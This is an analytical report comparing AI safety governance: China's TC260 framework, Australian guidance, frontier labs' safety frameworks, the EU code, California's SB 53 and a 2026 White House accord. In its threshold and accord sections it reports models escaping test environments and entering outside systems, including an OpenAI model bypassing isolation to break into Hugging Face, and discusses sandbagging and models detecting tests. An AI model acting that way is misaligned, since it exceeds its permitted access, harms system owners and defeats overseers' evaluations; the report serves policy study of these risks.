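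The later additions on society are less contentious. According to Jiang, TC260 warned in version 2.0 that demand for traditional labour would fall markedly, that disorderly building of data centres was using up electricity, land and water, and that people could become emotionally dependent on products that imitate human company. Companies would not detect any of these problems by examining only their own products. A firm that replaces its recruiters, for example, knows about its own decision, but only a government or someone else with national figures can see a change in the labour market.

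Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 of the framework and ask how the Communist Party ranks them. The framework doesn't make this clear, but China's binding AI rules give some indication. So far, their main purpose has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

### What developers, providers and users have to do

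Version 1.0 had separate guidelines for four kinds of reader.

| Reader | Guidelines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | Assess models for bias, write detailed test reports, be able to go back to an earlier version |
| Service providers | 10 | Publish what the product can and can't do, monitor it, report incidents to the authorities |
| Users in key areas, such as government and critical infrastructure | 9 | Grade the risks, record when staff overrule the AI, be ready to switch to people or older methods |
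| General users | 6 | Choose reputable products, keep sensitive information out of them, protect children from overuse |

Service providers should review developers' statements of responsibility, so that responsibility can be traced back through every model a product relies on. This duty addresses a gap in the NIST framework, which doesn't mark the boundaries between companies' responsibilities. In the hiring case, the vendor would need such a statement from the frontier model's developer and could no longer assume that someone else had checked the model.

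TC260 expects little of the employer. The employer isn't in a key area, so only the six guidelines for general users apply, and none of them covers checking a tool for unfair decisions. Rejected applicants aren't among the four groups the guidelines address, although TC260 did want a channel for public complaints about AI.

In version 2.0, TC260 began organizing its guidance by stages of a system's life instead of by four types of reader. The four stages in version 3.0 are research and development, building and deploying an application, running it, and using it. SESEC expects this structure to leave fewer gaps, and it suits a firm with several roles, which can now read one chapter for each thing it does. The change is limited, because the first stage still applies mostly to developers and the last to users. In the middle stages, however, the same chapter may apply to both a vendor and an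 employer that run a hiring tool together, which makes it less clear who does what.

Version 3.0 is meant to make responsibilities clearer. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the website of China's national radio, companies should build safety into every step from a product's design to its retirement. Government departments concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring, and industry bodies collect cases and pass on warnings. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped to draft the framework, described a system that combines self-assessment by companies, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC centre, said that China still lacks routine expert testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of how robust safeguards are.

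### How voluntary the Chinese framework is

The framework itself is not legally binding. The official announcement of version 2.0, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a technical document. But much of its content is already required by law. TC260 tells developers to follow the rules on personal information, cross-border data and export controls, which they must do anyway. China has also had binding rules on public generative AI services since August 2023, a year before the first framework.

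Other parts preview later rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States does with NIST's. They also conclude that the framework is written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, despite its official English translation. Part of version 1.0 makes sense only for such readers. For example, TC260 wanted systems above a certain level of computing power to be registered, which no company can arrange by itself.

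Some guidance falls between voluntary and mandatory. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" at the start of its number marks it as a recommended national standard, not a mandatory one. Providers may depart from it, but would be unwise to do so without a good explanation for the regulator.

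The Chinese framework is voluntary, but firms have a reason to read it because it indicates what binding rules may later require. Australian firms had a similar reason to read the 2024 standard while the government was considering mandatory guardrails, but they lost much of it when the government chose to rely on existing law.

### Discrimination and loss of control compared

Both countries' guidance covers discrimination. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework lists grounds including ethnicity, nationality, gender, age and health, and its main remedies are filtering the training data and checking the outputs. For an AI hiring tool, the developer would do most of that work. Under the Australian practices, the employer would identify whom the tool might disadvantage, test it and keep monitoring the results.

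Each approach catches a fault that the other could miss. Suppose the employer sets the tool to favour people without career gaps, and so shuts out applicants who have been ill. Clean training data won't prevent this, but an employer that follows the Australian guidance has a fair chance of noticing it. The developer's checks are more likely to catch a fault in the frontier model, which a single employer is unlikely to spot.

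Only China's framework names the risk that an AI system will try to take control from people. Australia's sixth practice, "Maintain human control", most naturally means that a recruiter, for example, can overrule a tool's ranking or switch the tool off. This works only if the tool does not prevent her from doing so. An AI agent that copied itself to another company's servers before anyone could stop it would defeat this kind of control, and none of Australia's ten guardrails or six practices is specifically about that danger.

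Australia could argue that warning employers about power-seeking models would only waste their time, because employers can do nothing about such models. This is a good defence of *Foundations*, but it is less convincing for the longer version, which has the same six headings and is also written for developers.

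## AI companies' own frameworks for severe risks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set its own thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

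Three companies already had such a document. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates its first version to 17 May 2024, days before the summit. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, keeps a comparison of these documents, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists twelve developers with a published framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. None of the twelve is Chinese.

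### Three frameworks compared

The three oldest frameworks are still the most influential. They are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now at version 2, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its policy as current. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework.

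| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Size of harm | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Severe" harm and, since April 2026, some "significant" harm below that |
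| Test for including a risk | No fixed test, but each risk report must give the criteria used | Five criteria | Research on where severe risks are most likely to arise |
| Readers | Staff, the board, a separate trust, the public, sometimes outside reviewers | An internal advisory group, the chief executive, the board, the public, staff on request | Internal reviewers and the public, with governments and outside experts where appropriate |
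| Who can change it | The board, after consulting the trust | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | The company, which reviews it periodically |

("Misaligned" AI pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The trust is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps to choose its directors.)

OpenAI has the most explicit test for what belongs in its framework. It tracks a risk closely only if the risk is:

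- plausible, with an identifiable path from the model to severe harm
- measurable, so that tests of the model can track the danger
- severe, by the figures in the table
- "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that society couldn't correct it in time

These criteria make the scope easier to predict and to criticise, but requiring risks to be measurable can exclude severe ones. A nuclear explosion could easily meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, yet the company moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked categories in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information. They became a "research category", which OpenAI studies but doesn't test for in the same way before every release. Sandbagging,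 where a model underperforms on a test, is also a research category, although it could make the tests for all the tracked risks worthless.

Anthropic has the most elaborate rules about who can read its risk reports on its models, which it publishes every three to six months. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and other staff with normal clearance receive a lightly redacted one. Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version. If a model can largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must also pay for, or at least arrange, a review by outsiders with no financial interest in the company.

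OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of test results. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without it. The group's support inside the company is also in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, while OpenAI maintained that the team still existed. Google's arrangements are harder to judge. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, found the new governance section thin and saw little accountability to anyone outside the company.

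The public can read what Anthropic and OpenAI publish, but neither company gives them a part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Affected people are in a similar position in the NIST framework, but the harms covered by the companies' frameworks could reach everyone.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might do, or might help a person do. OpenAI has two for each tracked risk, High and Critical. Its High threshold for biological weapons works as follows:

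1. Staff describe a path to severe harm. In this case, a person with only basic technical training uses a model to create a known biological threat.
2. They decide how much help is too much. The model crosses the threshold if it gives such people meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could.
3. Before release, they run automated tests and compare the results with levels set in advance. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. Experts may follow up with slower studies, some of them in laboratories.
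4. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.
5. If it has, the company must make the model harder to steal and harder to misuse. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it and limit who gets access. It then tests whether these safeguards work.
6. The group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model.

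The Critical threshold covers much greater abilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. A model that reaches it needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

At no point up to step 5 does anyone estimate the chance of an attack. The following invented figures show why that is attractive. Testers give 40 novices a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. With a search engine, 4 out of 20 succeed, and with the model 13 out of 20 do, so the model raises the success rate from 20% to 65%, or by 45 percentage points. Suppose that real attackers would succeed at the same rates, which is generous to them. The model's contribution then depends on how many people try:

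- one attempt every 1,000 years: 0.001 × 0.45 = 0.00045 extra successes a year
- one attempt every year: 1 × 0.45 = 0.45 extra successes a year

Competent analysts could defend either figure, though the two differ by a factor of a thousand. They would still agree that 13 is much more than 4, and the developer can start work on safeguards without resolving the disagreement about terrorists.

Likelihood comes back in step 6, however, because deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk requires estimating how often attackers will try and how often they will succeed. OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticized this omission for the safeguards against misuse, and also found the High threshold for cyber attacks vague. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expresses probabilities in words throughout.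 For instance, it judges unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive to be "very unlikely". This is more open than leaving the estimate unstated, but readers may attach quite different numbers to the phrase.

A threshold also divides a gradual danger into just two categories. Google normally treats a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable. But a model with 100 million users that falls just below a level could do more harm than one with 100 vetted users that falls just above it. Unlike China's risk levels, company thresholds mostly don't account for the number of users. In April 2026 Google added a lower set of levels for some risks, which helps cover models below the original levels but still doesn't reflect how many people use a model.

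Thresholds are also only as useful as the tests for whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It revised the threshold's definition that month, in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools merely prevent progress from slowing down. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration. That aim is coherent, but sceptics will notice that the definition kept changing as models came closer to meeting it. They can at least check the changes, because Anthropic publishes all of them.

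Models that recognise tests are another difficulty. The weapons risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on whether the model knew it was being tested and whether it underperformed on purpose. Any developer that relies on thresholds now needs to make similar checks.

### Whose risk is the baseline?

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A fixed baseline prevents the gradual increase in risk described earlier, in which each release is only slightly riskier than the last.

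All three companies, though, allow themselves to consider competitors' actions when deciding on safeguards. Google may count an added risk as low if similar models with few protections are already public. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic must admit when the absolute risk is high, and its board and the trust must both approve a decision that relies heavily on comparison with competitors.

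Anthropic's position used to be much stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company doesn't unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

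The earlier example of ten developers supports Anthropic's argument, since extra caution by nine of them barely changed the combined risk. But all ten can make the same argument, including the reckless one, and then nobody stops. Anthropic tries to address this with two conditional promises. If it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions. Both promises depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably the most likely case.

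### A model that reached the highest threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at a Critical level, and expected to update its framework before it had one. It would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. But on 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have critical cyber abilities, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

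The threshold changed what the company did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a hold on its largest planned run and stricter isolation for any work involving Astra. New monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. OpenAI probably would not have accepted these measures if it regarded its framework as publicity.

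It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Some Astra training continued under the new controls, so development slowed but didn't entirely halt. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards for the work it allowed, but Version 2 contains no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check this, and OpenAI had not made the promised update first.

Another OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This case is difficult for any framework built on thresholds, because the harm happened while the company was still finding out what the model could do. OpenAI's framework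 already required safeguards during development, but only for models at the Critical level.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google adds manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyber attacks in its first framework, but removed the category in April 2025. Its main reasons were that persuasion didn't fit the new criteria for severe harm and that many of its dangers called for solutions across society, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI said it would continue to ban political manipulation in its rules for models and users, and to investigate covert influence campaigns.

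OpenAI didn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Persuasion plausibly fails the last one, because a false belief usually spreads over time and people can argue against it. It may also fail the severity criterion, since it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a chatbot's arguments.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". The old Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Someone with such a model could presumably get an engineer to disable a safety system or a guard to open a door, and labelling laws wouldn't help much. thezvi agreed that society also has to respond to persuasion, but didn't accept that this relieves OpenAI of its part.

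This criticism is strongest against the complete removal. OpenAI had just created its research categories for dangers that didn't yet meet the criteria, and it could have put persuasion there. (thezvi also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which recommended exactly that.)

Google took the opposite approach five months later, in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Flynn and colleagues said the threshold put into practice Google's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

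The two companies may have looked at the same evidence but applied different criteria. Google looks for areas where severe harm is likely to arise and, unlike OpenAI, doesn't require the harm to be immediate or beyond remedy. A danger that builds up over many conversations can therefore meet Google's criteria but not OpenAI's.

Google's threshold can also be criticised because manipulation is difficult to measure at the scale that matters. Suppose that a human-written leaflet changes 1.5% of readers' votes and a chatbot changes 2%. Among 50 million users, the extra half a percentage point is 250,000 votes. An experiment would need about 11,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even if it did, the effect might not count, because the threshold is about substantial changes in people's beliefs and the effect on any single user is tiny. Google is therefore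 more likely to catch a model that has a large effect on a few people than one that has a small effect on many.

Adding manipulation was still the better choice because a threshold requires testing, which will produce evidence about how persuasive models are.

### The EU's code and California's SB 53

Laws have since limited the companies' freedom to choose. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and these developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it.

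| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, but linked to duties in the AI Act | Law |
| Who needs a framework | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Size of harm | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
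| Dangers named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Expert-level help with such weapons; cyber attacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades control |

The EU's idea of harm is much broader. METR's (2025) sample framework for companies that follow the code defines systemic risk to include foreseeable large-scale harm to fundamental rights. Discrimination against millions of job applicants could qualify. But it isn't one of the four named dangers, which a company short of time will address first.

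California's definition covers fewer kinds of risk than the companies' own but sets a far lower threshold for harm. An accident that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would fall well short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's framework. The gap is even wider for financial damage, since OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" is at least 200 times California's figure. California also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so a model that contributed to one death in each of 200 separate incidents wouldn't meet the threshold, however similar the causes.

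The companies have responded with extra documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its voluntary policy and addresses SB 53's thresholds in a separate compliance framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for both California's law and the EU's code. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework 13 months earlier. A developer can therefore exclude a risk from its own framework and still have to manage it for a regulator.

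Keeping voluntary frameworks separate from the documents the law requires makes the voluntary ones shorter and lets a company promise more than the law demands without turning every goal into a legal duty. But it also makes the voluntary promises easier to weaken, because the company can change them without changing the text that a regulator enforces. According to GovAI, the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. This is an achievement for voluntary guidance, although it means that the regulated firms largely designed the form of the regulation.

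### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52%. The most common gaps were numerical limits on acceptable risk, clear points at which development would stop, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

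The 52% is the most useful of these figures because it means that the weakest companies could improve a lot by copying others, but that nearly half of what the researchers were looking for didn't exist anywhere. This fits Ziosi and colleagues' finding that frontier safety practice often departs from established risk management.

For the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, one of which was safety frameworks. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its choice of indicators isn't neutral, but it publishes the evidence behind the grades.

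Both studies predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest version, and neither measures whether a framework prevents harm. Stelling and colleagues also give credit for precision. A company that stated a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years would score higher, even if it couldn't tell whether its model was within the limit. Outsiders could at least dispute the number, but a high score would mostly show that a document resembled those of older industries, where engineers have decades of accident records.

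### Bias, privacy and jobs

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for discrimination, loss of privacy or unemployment. Critics of a focus on catastrophe object that these harms are already happening, and that boards and chief executives pay attention to what is in the framework. The companies reply that they handle other risks elsewhere. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, Google to its AI Principles and other responsibility practices, and OpenAI to wider safety work, including research on bias.

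Keeping the documents separate makes sense for two reasons. Capability thresholds suit dangers that appear when a model becomes able to do something new, but a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, so there is no level of capability at which a developer should start to worry about bias. A framework that covered every risk would also leave the people who run it less time for rare disasters.

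The reply is weaker on accountability. Anthropic has to publish regular reports on catastrophic risk, tell its board about them and sometimes submit them to outside reviewers, but the policy creates no comparable duty for bias. A usage policy also mainly restricts customers. It can forbid an employer to discriminate with a hiring tool, but it doesn't oblige the developer to check whether the model rates foreign qualifications lower. The companies may well check this anyway, but outsiders would have much less basis for holding them to account if they stopped.

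OpenAI's five criteria help to show how these harms drop out. Discrimination in hiring is plausible and measurable, but it isn't new, and employers can correct it. Privacy violations can be irreversible, though they seldom kill thousands of people. Unemployment is the hardest to exclude. Suppose AI put 5 million people out of work, and each lost $50,000 a year:

- lost wages: 5,000,000 × $50,000 = $250 billion a year

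That loss is within OpenAI's range for severe harm if lost wages count as economic damage, though an economist might count far less because employers would save much of the same money. The harm would also be new on such a scale. But it doesn't meet the requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because governments can pay benefits and people can retrain. The remedy for the largest of these harms therefore lies with governments. No usage policy covers that harm either, because an employer that replaces its recruiters with software is using the product as intended.

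## The 2026 White House accord and other pledges by AI companies

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge about the safety of frontier models. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. President Trump also signed it and posted it on social media. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general, following the new federal name for the technology.

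The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under it, all six companies have the same four tasks, which the White House calls layers. Unlike the Seoul commitments of 2024, the accord includes no commitment to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

### Four layers of control

The signatories agreed that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

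1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems

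Suppose a company tests a new model on computers that should have no internet access. The software that blocks access is a control. The internal team tries to get past it and checks that somebody responds when the alarm goes off. The auditor repeats some of this work or reads the team's records. If there is a gap, the committee asks the managers when they will close it.

Several checks are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Imagine that the controls miss 1 dangerous fault in 10, the internal team misses 1 in 10 of those, and the auditor misses 1 in 10 of what remains:

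- the auditor runs its own tests: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 1 fault in 1,000 gets through
- the auditor only reads the internal team's records: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 1 in 100 gets through

The accord allows either kind of audit, although one lets through ten times as many faults as the other.

The board committee isn't in this calculation because it doesn't look for faults. It matters when a company already knows about a danger and does nothing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who had heard those warnings themselves might have acted on them. (They might also have deferred to the executives. A founder who controls most of a company's votes can replace its directors, however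 independent they are on paper.)

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices. Anthropic, for instance, was sending regular risk reports to its board. Companies that had no outside auditor or board committee for safety probably have to change more to meet the accord.

### The risks in the accord

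Under the accord, the controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Three of the six signatories made that promise after their own models had got out of evaluation environments, the computer systems where developers test models and which they try to keep separate from the outside world. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from such an environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which a model got out. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism for isolating it from the web, as Deutscher recounts.

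The accord doesn't name discrimination, loss of privacy, unemployment or manipulation. It also omits nuclear and radiological weapons, which Google's own framework covers, and AI that automates AI research, which worries all three developers with the oldest frameworks. It contains no phrase like "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Anthropic warned investors about in a leaked prospectus that the press reported on in the same week.

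A careful company could still read the accord broadly, because the three areas are examples and the controls must also monitor alignment, which covers a model that pursues the wrong goal in any field. NIST left alignment out of its AI framework, so its inclusion in a White House document is a real change. But the accord doesn't specify what a company should measure to monitor alignment.

### Failed controls and harmed people

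NIST lists harms to people, organisations and ecosystems, and ISO's Guide 51 starts from injury and damage. In the accord, however, risk is mostly the possibility that a company's controls don't work. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the four layers are meant to ensure that systems behave as expected and that companies find and fix problems promptly.

These invented cases show where the two approaches differ:

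| Case | Did a control fail? | Did anyone suffer harm? |
|---|---|---|
| During a test, a model gets onto the internet, reads a public web page and stops | Yes | No |
| During a test, a model enters a hospital's computers and disables its appointment system | Yes | Yes |
| A hiring tool marks down foreign qualifications, though the frontier model behind it passed every safety check | No | Yes |

An auditor who followed the accord would investigate the web page and the hospital. Someone who started from harm to people would also investigate the hospital, but would choose the hiring tool instead of the web page.

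The web page shows why it is useful to look for failed controls. The company gets a warning before anybody is hurt, and it can act on the warning without knowing how likely a disaster is. Suppose models escape from their test environments 20 times a year. One expert thinks that 1 escape in 1,000 would end in disaster, and another thinks 1 in a million:

- first expert: 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 disasters a year
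- second expert: 20 × 0.000001 = 0.00002 disasters a year

If the company reduces the escapes from 20 to 2, both figures fall by nine-tenths. The experts can go on disagreeing, and the company has made progress either way. (This assumes that the two remaining escapes are no worse than the average. Better controls might stop only the clumsy ones.)

According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the auditors' task is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The hiring tool can work as intended and still treat applicants unfairly, because its designers never thought about foreign qualifications.

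The word "unintended" has a similar weakness. If a company tells its model to probe a stranger's server for vulnerabilities, the company intends the access, so the accord, read literally, doesn't cover it, even though the server's owner never agreed. "Without the owner's permission" would have been a better test and easier for an auditor to apply.

The public has a small part in the text. According to Deutscher, the signatories hold each company responsible for the safety of what it builds and for earning the trust of its customers and the public. Companies are therefore expected to reassure outsiders, who have no role in deciding which risks matter. The auditors report to the board committee, so outsiders depend on the company to learn the findings.

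### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". One reason he gave for leaving safety to the companies was that frontier models are complex and very hard for outsiders to get into. If that is true, it is also a problem for the accord, which relies on outside auditors to do much the same thing.

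Among the signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Zuckerberg wanted the public to have confidence that the technology works as intended. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, spoke of working together to "win safely". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

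Huang argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, and that developers were "moving together as one". Moving together is probably the best reason for a joint pledge, because a company that delays a model after a bad audit may lose customers to a competitor that never commissioned one. If all six companies have auditors, each has less to lose by delaying a model. But a company can rely on this only if it can tell whether the other five are keeping their promises, and the accord gives it no way to do so.

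Nobody enforces the accord, and companies face no penalty for breaching it. If an auditor found a fault that would take a month to fix, and the model would earn $500 million in that month, a company that acted on the finding would lose $500 million. Under the accord, it could ignore the fault and lose nothing unless the fault later caused an accident. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm, since the American people suffer the consequences of unsafe decisions.

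"Only" seems too strong. OpenAI paused some of its training in August under a voluntary framework, so companies do sometimes make real sacrifices without a legal order. But Pascal is right about the incentive, and it gets worse as the stakes rise, because a company loses the most from a month's delay when its most capable model is ready.

Companies that break the accord may also be breaking the law. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs rely on a California law about access to computers and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. The accord could help plaintiffs in later cases, because a company that promised in September 2026 to stop its models from entering other systems would struggle to persuade a judge that nobody could have foreseen such a break-in.

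The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations. Voluntary frameworks have led to laws before, but a federal law doesn't look close. Trump opposes one, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete. For now, the accord is Washington's alternative to legislation.

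### Deadlines for December and January

The government has since added some supervision. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

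The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. (The December commitments name Musk's company as SpaceX rather than xAI.)

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
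| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance |

The accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But the deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

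The deadlines are in an awkward order because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could spend January learning how the company works. It could also help write the standards, but it would then be checking its own work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the board meeting is only an aim. The minimum standards are also internal, so they may differ among the six companies.

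### Who may audit a frontier developer

Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells assessments of this kind, argues that the accord has a large gap because it doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires, or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. She says two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

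Desai describes a developer that hires a firm to assess its safety controls but agrees on a narrow scope. The firm tests only what is in scope and writes a favourable report, which customers may then take as an endorsement of the whole system. In the hiring case, a vendor could read that a frontier model had passed an independent audit, when the auditor had checked only whether the model could help with a chemical weapon.

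Her remedies include:

- minimum qualifications for assessors
- disclosure of their commercial ties to the developer
- published methods
- independent review of the quality of their work
- reports that explain what the assessors left out

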